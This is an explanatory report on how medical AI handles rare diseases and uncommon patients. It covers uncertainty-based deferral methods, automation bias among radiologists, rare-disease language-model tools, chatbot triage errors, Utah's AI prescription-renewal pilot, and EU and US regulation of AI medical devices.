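| Confidence threshold | The score is close to the decision boundary | Confident errors |
| Model ensemble | Separately trained models disagree | Errors that all the models share |
| Conformal prediction | The set of plausible answers does not contain exactly one | Groups too small to affect an average guarantee |
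| Distance-based detection | The scan's features are far from those of the training scans | Rare diseases that look ordinary |

CoDoC and decision referral are both based on confidence thresholds. Nearly all of the scans in their test data were ordinary, so their good results show that thresholds sort ordinary scans well.

An ensemble runs several models on the same scan and measures how much they disagree. If five models put the risk of cancer at 1%, 30%, 4%, 60% and 12%, the scan is probably unlike the ones they learned from. A similar method needs only one network, which it runs many times while randomly switching off parts of it. Leibig and colleagues used this method in 2017, before their work on mammograms, in *Leveraging uncertainty information from deep neural networks for disease detection*. By referring the retinal photographs with the most uncertain results, up to 20% of the total,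 they raised accuracy on the rest above the level that the British health service recommends for retinopathy screening.

But models trained on the same scans can make the same mistake. Lindenmeyer and colleagues compared an ensemble with a single network that tracks how far each input is from the training data, using MIMIC-III intensive care records rather than images. The two predicted deaths about equally well (area under the ROC curve about 0.85), but the distance-aware network was better at recognising altered patient records. The alterations included random values and data swapped between patients, so the test shows more about corrupted records than about rare diseases.

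Conformal prediction gives a set of plausible answers instead of one. For each of n scans with known outcomes, developers calculate a score s, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. They sort the scores from lowest to highest and set the limit q to the score in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where α is the error rate they will accept. For a new scan, the set contains every answer whose s is at most q. If α is 5%, the set will contain the correct answer for at least 95% of patients. A person reads the scan if its set contains both "cancer" and "no cancer", or neither.

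The 95% is an average, and it holds only if new patients resemble those whose data the developers used to set the limit. If a subtype affects 1% of patients, the system could be wrong about everyone who has it and still meet the guarantee.

The method can still reduce errors on unusual tissue, mostly by sending those cases to a pathologist. Olsson, Kartasalo and colleagues (2022) tested it on prostate biopsies in *Estimating diagnostic uncertainty in artificial intelligence assisted pathology using conformal prediction*. For 794 ordinary biopsies, it cut the errors in cancer detection from 14 to one and flagged 22% of the biopsies as unreliable. For biopsies with atypical tissue, the errors fell from 44 to three, but the system flagged 80%. It gave a firm answer for only about 36 atypical biopsies, so its error rate among them was 8%, compared with less than 0.2% among the ordinary biopsies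 it decided.

Distance-based detection measures unfamiliarity most directly. A common version is the Mahalanobis distance:

D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

Here z is the list of features the network computes from the new scan, μ is their average in the training data, and Σ describes how they vary together. A large D means the combination of features is unusual, even if each feature on its own is not.

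In *On the use of Mahalanobis distance for out-of-distribution detection with neural networks for medical imaging*, Anthony and Kamnitsas (2023) trained models on chest X-rays without medical devices and tested whether Mahalanobis distance could detect pacemakers. They found that no single layer of the network gave the best features for every kind of anomaly, and that using several detectors at different depths was more reliable than using one. A developer who doesn't know which anomaly to expect therefore can't tune a single detector for it.

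A pacemaker is easy to see, though it has little bearing on most diagnoses. None of the methods in the table would flag a deadly metaplastic tumour that looks like a benign lump, because it resembles thousands of training scans. Its distance from those scans is small, the models in an ensemble agree on it, and the conformal set contains only "no cancer". The methods are more useful for rare cancers that look unusual but get a low score.

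For such cancers, a distance check would add little reading work if it only brought in a second reader. If it flagged 5% of all scans in a programme like MASAI, about nine in ten of these would otherwise have had one reader, so the average would rise from 1.1 to about 1.145 readings per scan. The programme would save 43% of the reading work instead of 45%. The same check is a weaker safeguard in a programme where software clears scans alone, because nobody reads a cleared scan if the check misses its tumour.

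### Readers who see the score

If nothing flags the scan, the single radiologist who reads it is the only remaining safeguard under the MASAI rule. Experiments suggest that seeing the software's result can make radiologists less likely to notice its mistakes.

Sánchez describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists each classified 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw a suggested category for each mammogram and believed it came from a new AI product, but the researchers had made the suggestions up. The first ten were right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

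| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were right less than half the time after a wrong suggestion. The effect may be a different size in a clinic, because almost a third of the suggestions were wrong, far more than in a working product, and no patient depended on the answers. The study also compared results on different mammograms, so harder cases could explain some of the drop.

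Another experiment is closer to the situation of the woman with the rare cancer, because it looked at cancers that the software had failed to flag. Ten British screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. Sánchez reports that for cancers the software missed, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The study was small and contained an unusually high number of errors, but it compared each reader with herself, which makes the direction of the effect more credible.

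These figures allow a rough comparison of the ways to organise reading. Of the cancers that the software misses, a single radiologist finds 71% without AI and 39% when shown the AI's result. If two radiologists work independently and each finds 71%, together they would find 92%. If the software clears the scan alone, nobody finds any. Real readers tend to miss the same difficult tumours, so 92% is too high, but the ranking is probably right.

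When the software gives one of these cancers a low score, only one radiologist therefore reads the scan, and that radiologist sees a score indicating that it is probably normal. MASAI's results were still good, most likely because the software misses few of the cancers that radiologists can see, and its marks help them find others. On average, the gain on typical cancers can outweigh the loss on unusual ones, as in the table of old and new software.

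Programmes can reduce the effect by hiding the score at first. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, the two radiologists did not see the AI's result, and the software acted as a third reader that could send a scan to a joint discussion. This keeps the radiologists' judgements independent, but both must still read every scan. A single reader could instead record her verdict before seeing the AI's marks, much as the doctors in the sepsis simulation prescribed before seeing any advice. Hiding the score won't help if low-scoring scans arrive in a separate list, because readers can tell from the list that the scores are low.

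A programme could also send a random sample of low-scoring scans to a second reader to find out what single readers miss. With 90,000 low-scoring scans a year, a 2% sample is 1,800 scans. Those scans would contain about two cancers, given the detection rate in MASAI and the share of cancers that scored below 10 in Norway. The sample could show whether radiologists are becoming careless in general, but it would take decades to show how well they detect a rare subtype.

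## Language models and patients with rare diseases

Mammography software can learn about metaplastic carcinoma only from scans of women who had it. A large language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learns by predicting how text continues. Its training text usually includes medical books and articles, so the model may be able to describe a disease that is missing from a large hospital's records. Doctors know many rare diseases only from published case reports, and a model's training text could include all of these reports.

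### What published text leaves out

Mild, early or untidy forms of a disease are also scarce in medical text, because textbooks describe the typical patient and doctors tend to write up striking or instructive cases. Doctors who write case reports already know the diagnosis and can choose the details that lead to it, while a doctor at a first visit hears irrelevant details as well.

Wu, Sun and Cross (2025) point out in *RDMA* that published case studies are usually a few hundred words long, while real clinical notes run to thousands and are full of abbreviations and misspellings. In one set of hospital notes, earlier annotators read "NPH" as normal pressure hydrocephalus, a build-up of fluid in the brain, when it meant a type of insulin. The language model Llama 3.3 scored 0.70 out of 1 at finding mentions of rare diseases in one collection of annotated texts, but only 0.23 in real notes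 from MIMIC-III. Larger models did not do consistently better.

RDMA, Wu and colleagues' system, adds tools such as a dictionary of abbreviations and scored 0.59 on the same notes. It also flags doubtful annotations for an expert to review, which cut the number to re-check from 333 to 122. RDMA found 62% of the mentions on its own and 96% with the expert's help. Using deferral in record-keeping this way could make more rare patients visible in databases, since over half of Orphanet's disease codes have no direct match in the standard hospital coding system.

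Extra training on patient cases can make the gap worse. *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025) reports that such training raised accuracy on cases similar to the training data but often lowered it on outside groups, including one of rare-disease patients. The paper suggests that the models had memorised links between particular diseases and symptoms. It argues for a different training method, which may have influenced the comparison, but the drop would be expected if clinic patients differ from those in the training cases.

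### Flagging a rare disease at the first visit

People with a rare disease wait an average of 4.7 years for a diagnosis, according to *RareLens* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). One reason is that nobody considers a rare disease at the first visit, so nobody orders the right tests. *RareAlert* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) presents the team's first system, which is designed to raise the possibility at that visit, using only the patient's medical history, physical examination, and basic details such as age and sex.

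Ten language models each read every case independently and gave it a risk score from 0 to 100, with reasons. A conventional machine-learning model then learned to combine the ten scores into one. The team then trained a single small language model to reproduce the combined score and the reasoning, so that a clinic could run it on its own computers without sending patient data elsewhere.

The table shows the area under the ROC curve on the January test set.

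| Method | Area under the curve |
|---|---|
| RareAlert | 0.917 |
| Ten scores combined by machine learning | 0.912 |
| Simple average of the ten scores | 0.909 |
| GPT-5 alone | 0.905 |
| GPT-4.1 alone | 0.896 |
| Three AI "physicians" discussing the case | 0.747 |

RareAlert's lead over GPT-5 is small, and models newer than GPT-5 were already available when the July paper repeated the comparison. The team attributes the gain to the variety of reasoning among the models, but its results only partly support this. GPT-4.1 had the largest influence on the combined score in 87% of cases, and RareAlert did best when it learned from one line of reasoning per case instead of several.

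At the chosen threshold, RareAlert detected 77.8% of rare cases and wrongly flagged 6.5% of the others. RareLens, the July system, keeps this first step and adds diagnosis, treatment and prognosis. On 8,567 rare cases, its first suggested diagnosis was correct 65.5% of the time at the first visit and 88.4% once test results were available. GPT-5 reached 57.1% and 81.0%.

The two papers appear inconsistent. In the January paper, the final model had about 4 billion parameters and the data set had 158,666 cases, 24% of them rare. In the July paper, the model had 32 billion parameters and the data set had 157,525 cases, 27% of them rare. Yet the main screening results are identical to three decimal places. Both papers report an accuracy of 0.892, which is consistent with the July share of rare cases, but the January share would give 0.897. At least one of the papers therefore probably describes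 the wrong model or data, and the results need to be independently replicated.

### Did the models already know the cases?

The team searched PubMed, an index of medical literature, for case reports on each rare disease and took more cases from MIMIC-IV hospital notes. If most of the rare cases are published reports and most of the others are hospital notes, a model could do well partly by telling the two sources apart. The team used a language model to put all the cases into a common format, which removes some differences in style but not the effect of each author's choice of which symptoms to mention. The "first visits" are reconstructed from reports and hospital records, so they may look quite different from a consultation with a family doctor.

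Published cases raise another problem, because the language models may already have been trained on them, including the diagnoses. Chen and colleagues kept all of each patient's data in either the training set or the test set, which prevents leakage from their own training but not from the earlier training of GPT-5, DeepSeek and the other models they used. PubMed abstracts are public and many full reports are free to read, so some overlap between the test cases and that earlier training data is likely, but its extent is unknown.

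The results hint at memorisation but don't prove it. In the team's main test, the software's first five suggestions at the first visit included the correct diagnosis in 80% of rare cases. In separate cases collected for a comparison with doctors, the figure was about 67% of the rare cases that the software had flagged. Memorised reports could explain the drop, but so could harder cases. Reports published after the models' training ended, or hospital records that were never public, would give a cleaner test. Memorisation matters less in comparisons between language models, which may all have had the same advantage, than in comparisons with doctors.

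### Tests against doctors

For that comparison, 23 doctors from ten hospitals assessed 371 rare-disease cases and 916 others. For each case, one doctor worked alone and another had access to RareLens. A case counted as correct at a later stage only if it had been correct at every earlier one.

| Share of the 371 rare cases | Doctors alone | Doctors with RareLens | RareLens alone |
|---|---|---|---|
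| Flagged at the first visit | 36.9% | 56.9% | 78.4% |
| Also diagnosed within five suggestions | 7.0% | 32.4% | 52.3% |
| Correct through all stages | 0.8% | 10.0% | 21.3% |

RareLens found more than twice as many of the rare cases as doctors alone, partly because it flagged more people. At the first step, overall accuracy ranged from 76.4% to 82.9% across the three groups. Even if RareLens had the highest accuracy, it must have wrongly flagged at least 15% of the patients without a rare disease, more than twice the rate in the team's own test. By the same calculation, the unaided doctors wrongly flagged at most 8%. Those doctors also could not look things up or ask a colleague, as they could in a clinic.

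Doctors with RareLens did worse than RareLens alone. They formed their own impression first and could then choose whether to see its output. This order guards against automation bias, but it may also have led doctors to dismiss correct warnings. The assisted doctor was right in 49.8% of cases where the unaided doctor was wrong at the first step, and wrong in 7.3% of cases where the unaided doctor was right. Some of these differences arose because the assisted and unaided doctors were different people.

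DeepRare, from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, is used later, to help identify which rare disease a patient has. *An agentic system for rare disease diagnosis with traceable reasoning* (2026) describes it as a language-model system that draws on more than 40 specialised tools and up-to-date knowledge sources. LabMedica's *AI Model Outperforms Clinicians in Rare Disease Detection* reports that DeepRare's first suggestion was correct in 64.4% of cases, compared with 54.6% for experienced doctors. Particle News reports that the comparison covered 163 cases, so DeepRare was right in about 16 more cases than the doctors. With so few cases, the true advantage could be close to zero or about twice as large as measured.

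LabMedica also writes that specialists agreed with DeepRare's logic 95.4% of the time. *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026) explains that this figure measures the accuracy of the references DeepRare cites, which ten specialists checked in 180 cases. A system can cite genuine, relevant papers and still give the wrong diagnosis.

The same paper reports that DeepRare covers 3,134 diseases, fewer than half of the more than 7,000 in Orphanet. If a patient's disease is not among the 3,134, a ranking of those diseases can't include the right answer. However, developers can add new knowledge to DeepRare without retraining it, which is an advantage over a model that must learn each disease from patient records. BMJ's *Reasoning Based AI in Rare Disease Diagnosis* (2026) describes this as welcome but notes that the clinical benefit is still unproven.

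### Why most flags would be wrong

Rare cases make up 27% of RareLens's benchmark but a far smaller share of patients at an ordinary practice. Many of the patients with a rare disease at such a practice already have a diagnosis and don't need to be flagged.

Suppose 100 of 100,000 people have an undiagnosed rare disease, and a screening tool has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. It flags 90 of the 100 but also 9,990 of the 99,900 others, so fewer than one flag in 100 is correct. The table repeats the calculation for 100,000 patients using RareAlert's published sensitivity and false-positive rate.

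| Patients with a rare disease | Correct flags | Wrong flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.2%, as in the July benchmark | 21,156 | 4,732 | 82% |
| 3.5%, the low estimate for all rare diseases together | 2,723 | 6,272 | 30% |
| 1% | 778 | 6,435 | 11% |
| 0.1% | 78 | 6,494 | 1.2% |

RareAlert's reported 82% therefore applies only where more than a quarter of patients have a rare disease. At a prevalence of one in 1,000, only about one in 84 flagged patients would have a rare disease. If the false-positive rate is 15%, as the comparison with doctors implies, fewer than one in 190 would. The false-positive rate could also be lower in a family practice, because a rare disease may be easier to rule out in a patient with a sprained ankle than in a patient in hospital. But for half of the flags to be correct at that prevalence, the tool would have to wrongly flag fewer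 than one in 1,000 patients without a rare disease, compared with 65 in 1,000 now.

The team set RareAlert's threshold where the sum of sensitivity and specificity is highest, a method that doesn't account for how common the disease is. Chen and colleagues suggest that clinics adapt the threshold to their resources, but RareAlert already misses 22% of rare cases, and a stricter threshold would miss more.

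The value of a flag also depends on what doctors do next. If a missed diagnosis is several hundred times as harmful as the burden of a few extra questions, asking them is worthwhile even when only one flag in 84 is right. Sending all 84 patients for genetic tests is much harder to justify. Neither RareAlert nor RareLens has had a prospective trial, so nobody knows how doctors would respond after dozens of false flags, or whether patients would get a diagnosis sooner.

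### Health chatbots in an emergency

Patients can also ask a chatbot before they see any doctor. In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that can suggest how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it independently in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 30 scenarios, each with and without findings such as blood test results, and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, which gave 960 responses. The chatbot had to choose one of four levels of urgency, from staying at home to going to the emergency department. Three doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

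ChatGPT Health recommended care that was not urgent enough in 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (52%). It also told 65% of patients who could have stayed at home to see a doctor, but sent none of them to an emergency department. Its advice on borderline cases changed more often when family or friends in the scenario played down the symptoms.

The 52% error rate is not very reliable because the 64 responses cover only two illnesses, diabetic ketoacidosis and an asthma attack that four doses from an inhaler had not relieved. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, the chatbot made no such error in 128 responses. Adding these to the original 64 lowers the error rate to 17%, so the rate depends heavily on which emergencies the researchers include.

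The chatbot's performance differed between the two illnesses. It recognised emergencies with a classic presentation but often failed when the danger lay in how the illness was likely to progress. In the asthma case, it noted that carbon dioxide in the blood was rising, an early sign of failing breathing, but then reasoned that the patient could still speak in full sentences. Both illnesses are common, but an atypical form of a rare disease would pose a similar problem because the patient's symptoms would not match the textbook description.

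Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* that the test resembled an exam, because the chatbot could not ask questions and had to answer by choosing a letter. They gave the same scenarios to six general-purpose models, but not to ChatGPT Health. For the two emergencies, the models' error rate was 17% with the original instructions, 50% when they answered freely and 21% when they chose a letter in reply to a message written in a patient's own style.

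This shows that the format matters, but not that the exam made the models look worse, since free answers had the highest error rate. All of those errors were advice to see a doctor the same day, which counted as not urgent enough because the right answer was the emergency department. Many free answers also advised going to hospital if a particular sign appeared, and a single-message test can't follow that up. With the original instructions, all eight errors concerned the asthma patient without test results. Both studies therefore found the same weakness but differ on its size.

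Newer models also make such errors. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* describes a blinded test on questions about breathing problems. In high-risk scenarios, the advice was not urgent enough in 8% of responses from ChatGPT-5.5, 16% from Gemini 3.5 Flash and 22% from Grok 4.1. The exact rates are uncertain because each model gave only 50 responses in these scenarios.

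People make triage errors as well. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence*, nurses agreed with physicians on the urgency level for 53% of children, the older ChatGPT 4o for 76%, and Grok 3 for 47%. But a nurse who gives a child too low a level can still notice if the child gets worse in the waiting room. A consumer chatbot can only advise the user to seek help, so the handover depends on the patient, as it does with a home insulin pump.

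ChatGPT Health has one automatic form of escalation, a banner with a crisis helpline for people with suicidal thoughts. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that it worked unpredictably. For a 27-year-old who had thought about taking pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained only his symptoms and history, but in none of the 16 when the message also included normal laboratory results.

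### Prescription renewals in Utah

A service can instead set out in writing which cases a person must handle. In January 2026, Utah began a pilot in which software from the company Doctronic handles prescription renewals. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the software may not start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled or addictive drugs. Medical Economics (2026) reports that the pilot also excludes pain medication, drugs for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, injections and any drug that needs regular laboratory tests. About 190 drugs remain, including psychiatric medication and birth control.

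To use Doctronic's renewal service, patients must be in Utah, prove their identity and already have a prescription from a licensed provider. A chatbot asks about symptoms, side effects, other drugs, changes in health and whether they take the medicine as prescribed. The software should pass the request to a clinician if it is uncertain or finds a warning sign, a drug interaction or a reason not to take the drug. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that these patients go to a doctor at Doctronic's own telehealth service. Pharmacists can also refer any renewal to a company doctor, according to Healthesystems. Unlike a consumer chatbot, the service can therefore pass patients to a doctor.

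In the first phase, a doctor checks every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. Accounts differ on how long this lasts. Stanford FSI's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* puts the limit at the first 250 patients, with doctors checking the next 1,000 afterwards. Fortune (2026) puts it at the first 250 renewals in each category of medication, followed by checks on a random 10%. The difference matters for unusual patients because 250 patients spread over 190 drugs average little more than one per drug.

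Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The table converts the article's percentages into numbers per 1,000 requests.

| Software's decision | Doctors' judgement | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor wanted more information, second approved | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
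| Pass to a doctor | Doctor agreed that this was right | 193 |
| Pass to a doctor | Doctor considered it overly cautious | 87 |

The first doctor thus agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. Doctronic advertises 99.2% agreement with doctors, but its *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* attributes that figure to a separate study of treatment plans. Agreement in the pilot rises to 97% if approval by either doctor counts, but this method can only raise the figure, because the second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had doubts. All the reviewing doctors worked for the company, and the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent review.

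The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained in April that it had learned of the agreement only afterwards and called for the pilot's suspension. The Utah Department of Commerce (2026) refused, in part because a doctor was still reviewing every refill. After about three months, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents, but because doctors could stop the software's mistakes, this is little evidence of how safe it would be alone. Outside testers had also found weaknesses that someone could exploit by deliberately misleading the software, and the state had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

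If the software had sent renewals without prior review, 22 per 1,000 requests would have gone to a pharmacy without either doctor's approval. A random check of 10% would catch only about two of them, possibly after the patient had started taking the drug.

The written exclusions protect patients from dangerous drugs better than from unrecognised diseases. For example, a woman with an undiagnosed rare inherited clotting disorder may ask to renew a contraceptive pill that raises the risk of blood clots. If she feels well and reports no family history of clots, her answers contain no warning sign, and a doctor seeing the same answers would probably renew the pill too. If she mentions that she has recently become short of breath, the software should pass her request to a doctor.

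Her safety then depends on how cautious the software is with a vague symptom. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where doctors thought it too cautious. This would spare many patients a wait. But most people with mild breathlessness don't have a clot, so a change that looks right for nearly all of them could also cause the software to approve her prescription.

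## What regulators require for known data gaps and later changes

Doctronic's co-founder says the company can adjust how cautious its software is. Manufacturers of regulated medical devices have less freedom to make such changes, even to fix a known fault.

Suppose a company sells a model that warns ward staff when a patient is about to deteriorate. Forty hospitals in Europe and the United States use it for 1.2 million patients a year. Its training data covered 200,000 patients, 15 of whom had myasthenia gravis, a rare disease that weakens the muscles, including those used for breathing. The model relies heavily on blood oxygen, which can stay normal during a severe attack until shortly before breathing fails. After two deaths, doctors at one hospital find that the model raised no alarm for either patient. Across the 40 hospitals, about one patient a month arrives with such an attack.

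A doctor can change an insulin pump's limit for one patient, but the company would have to change this model for everyone. If the company lowered the alarm threshold to help 12 patients and the false alarm rate rose from 5% to 6%, staff would get about 12,000 more false alarms a year.

### Data and oversight under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act is binding law, and its Article 10 deals most directly with data gaps. The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the text as amended in July 2026. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. The data must have statistical properties suited to the people on whom the system will be used, and must take account of the setting in which it will be used. Developers must identify any data gaps that prevent compliance and work out how to address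 them.

The article sets no minimum number of patients. If one ward patient in 13,000 has myasthenia gravis, a representative sample of 200,000 contains about 15, so the company's data can be representative and still include too few of these patients for a model to learn from. The wording supports the company if it argues that such a small gap does not prevent compliance. It also supports an assessor who replies that a model intended for all ward patients needs data on those whose breathing fails in an unusual way.

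Combining data sets can satisfy the article, so the company could add records from specialist muscle clinics to its main collection. But those patients already have a diagnosis and close follow-up, and may look different from someone who arrives on a general ward at night.

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limitations, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Oversight measures should match the system's risk, autonomy and context of use, which again leaves much to judgement.

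The model raised no alarm for the two patients who died, so a stop button would not have helped them. Their nurses needed to know that, in this disease, the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that a patient is safe. The experiment with British mammography readers suggests that even knowing this may not be enough.

### When the Act will apply to medical devices

According to The Legal 500's *Navigating The Tricky Borders Of AI Scribes In Healthcare* (2026), an AI medical tool is high-risk if it meets two conditions: it is a medical device or a safety component of one, and EU device law requires an outside organisation, called a notified body, to assess it. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* states that the vast majority of AI devices meet both. The ward model would also meet them.

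The high-risk requirements do not apply to such devices yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law, came into force on 27 July 2026, according to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*. It postponed the requirements for AI in regulated products by a year, to 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). Until then, the company must follow the Medical Device Regulation, which requires risk management, clinical evidence and monitoring but has no detailed rules on training data.

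The Act's high-risk rules apply to systems on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Retraining the ward model could count as such a change, so repairing it might bring the product under stricter rules. This could discourage the company from making the repair, although device law would still require it to deal with a known danger.

Much of the AI Act might also stop applying to medical devices before 2028. The Omnibus empowers the Commission to limit AI Act requirements that duplicate device law, but manufacturers must satisfy both regimes until it does so, according to Taylor Wessing. The trade association MedTech Europe had wanted device law to be the only route to compliance, and in *AI Act deal lands* (2026) it complains that the Omnibus exempted industrial AI but not medical devices.

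A separate reform of device law goes further. On 3 December 2026, the European Parliament's health committee adopted its position by 28 votes to 3, with 6 abstentions. According to Calea Europeană's *PE sprijină stimularea inovării și dezvoltarea de noi dispozitive medicale*, the committee wants to remove overlapping requirements and have the Commission write rules tailored to AI devices. It would also let manufacturers make certain updates without repeating the full conformity assessment. The full Parliament was due to vote in mid-December and then negotiate with national governments. The ward model may therefore never have to meet Article 10 in its present form, and the data requirements that replace it could be as strict or much weaker.

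### Approving changes in advance in the United States

In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new FDA submission before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. A law of December 2022 created an exception, the predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer describes future changes in its application, and if the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another submission. Plans are optional, but a manufacturer that uses one must follow it.

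The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) recommends that a plan have three parts:

- a description of each specific change
- a protocol for collecting data, retraining, testing and informing users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together

The changes should keep the device within its intended use. The manufacturer and the FDA negotiate how specific a description must be, and the guidance isn't binding.

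Suppose the FDA authorised the ward model with a plan to retrain it yearly on new ward records, keeping the same inputs and the same kind of alarm. A new version must detect at least 85% of deteriorations and give false alarms for no more than 5% of other patients. The table shows how the possible repairs would probably fare, though the FDA could judge some of them differently.

| Repair | Probable route |
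|---|---|
| Retrain on more ward records | Fits the plan if the new version passes the tests |
| Add records from muscle clinics | Doubtful, because the plan specifies ward records |
| Add carbon dioxide readings as an input | New submission, because the plan keeps the inputs the same |
| Give no score to patients with myasthenia gravis | New submission if it significantly affects safety, because the plan covers only retraining |
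| Recommend when to start mechanical ventilation | New submission, because this is a new intended use |

Adding carbon dioxide readings is medically the most promising fix, since carbon dioxide can rise while oxygen still looks normal. The company could have included this change in its original plan only if it had foreseen the problem. A plan works best for gaps that a manufacturer knows about and expects to fill. For example, the FDA's guidance allows limited changes concerning a specific subpopulation, so a company could exclude a scarce group at first and state in the plan how many of these patients it must test before including them.

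A version retrained on ward records could miss all 12 deteriorating patients with myasthenia gravis and still pass both tests. If 60,000 of the 1.2 million patients deteriorate each year, those 12 make up 0.02% of the patients who deteriorate. The company could lawfully release the new version under the plan without having fixed the gap. To prevent this, the plan would need a separate test for the disease, with enough patients to make a pass meaningful.

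The company can warn hospitals before a repair is ready. If it makes a correction to reduce a health risk, it must report the correction to the FDA within ten working days of starting it.

The AI Act has a narrower version of the same idea. When a system keeps learning after sale, changes that the developer specified and documented at the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they don't require a new assessment.

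The FDA has no direct equivalent of Article 10. In January 2025 it issued draft guidance on the life cycle of AI devices, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*. The draft recommends that manufacturers describe where their data came from, how well the data represent the intended patients and how performance differs between groups. It is not binding, and the final version would not be either, as with the FDA's guidance on closed-loop devices. However, a company that ignores such recommendations can expect more questions during review.

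### From the rules to engineering work

Engineers need more precise instructions than "sufficiently representative". ISO 14971, the international standard for managing medical device risks, sets out a process in which the manufacturer identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, reduces unacceptable risks and checks the result after sale. The standard is voluntary, but most manufacturers follow it because regulators in Europe and the United States recognise it. Each manufacturer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk.

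ISO/TS 24971-2, a companion guidance document on machine learning, appeared in June 2026. It adds no requirements to ISO 14971, according to NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026). Its scope excludes large language models (ISO, 2026), so it would not cover a rare-disease tool such as RareLens.

CEN's *Medical devices* (2026), a final draft, recommends estimating risk from severity alone when nobody can estimate the probability of harm, the problem that undermined the risk-based approach earlier. With only 15 training patients, the company can't say how often the model misses myasthenia gravis, but a missed respiratory failure can kill, so it should treat the risk as serious. But nearly every rare disease on a hospital ward can kill, so a severity-only estimate doesn't show whether to work first on a disease that brings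 in one patient a month or one that brings in one a decade.

ISO 14971 ranks the ways to reduce a risk. The table applies them to the ward model.

| Priority | Type of measure | Possible use for myasthenia gravis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe design | Retrain with more patients or add carbon dioxide readings |
| 2 | Protective measures in the device | Withhold the score and tell staff to check the patient's breathing |
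| 3 | Information and training | Warn hospitals that the model may miss these patients |

The draft lists human oversight with a way to intervene under the second priority, but it lists the strategy for passing control to the user under the third, with the instructions. This ranking makes a handover one of the weakest safeguards, so a company should rely on it only when neither a better design nor a protective measure is feasible.

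Manufacturers can also restrict the intended use if the model performs worse for some groups. This is quick, but it works only when staff know the patient's diagnosis, and a first severe attack may come before the diagnosis.

Under CEN's draft, manufacturers should decide in advance when they will retrain a model and how they will return to an earlier version if an update goes wrong. For the ward model, going back would also bring back the original fault. Manufacturers should also set the criteria for accepting a model before development starts, because otherwise they may adjust the criteria to fit the results. The overall risk should include "silent" failures, which the user never learns about, as happened with the two missed deaths.

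The University of York's AMLAS method is stricter about the data themselves. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) explains how to build a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that a system is safe for a particular use. Its six stages run from defining the model's role to testing the model inside the finished product. The guidance is voluntary and concentrates on supervised learning from a fixed data set.

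At the data stage, developers list the ways real cases vary, then check that the data cover them. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of software that recognises 43 road signs in seven kinds of weather, at seven times of day and with eight degrees of obstruction. There are 43 × 7 × 7 × 8 = 16,856 combinations, and a systematic check might show that the data include no half-hidden 40 mph sign in light rain early in the morning.

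The company could have run the same check on the ward model before selling it. Suppose it had grouped patients by four age bands, three breathing rates and three oxygen levels, giving 36 combinations for each disease. The 15 patients with myasthenia gravis could fill at most 15 of these, so the check would have shown at least 21 empty combinations.

Hawkins and colleagues concede that complete data are impossible for most practical systems. Their method therefore requires developers to record which areas are incomplete and argue why the gaps do not make the system unsafe. A gap that might have gone unnoticed becomes a written claim that an assessor can challenge, but the assessor still has to decide whether the argument is good enough.

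The choice of dimensions matters just as much. In the ward model, a check of age, breathing and oxygen would reveal no gap if the company had forgotten to include disease as a dimension. Another example in the guidance is a model that predicts survival in liver failure, whose data should at minimum cover bilirubin levels from 5.13 to 32.49. In µmol/L, this is a roughly normal range, and severe liver failure can push bilirubin far above it. A data set could therefore meet the requirement without including the sickest patients, whose extreme values death-risk models also handled badly.

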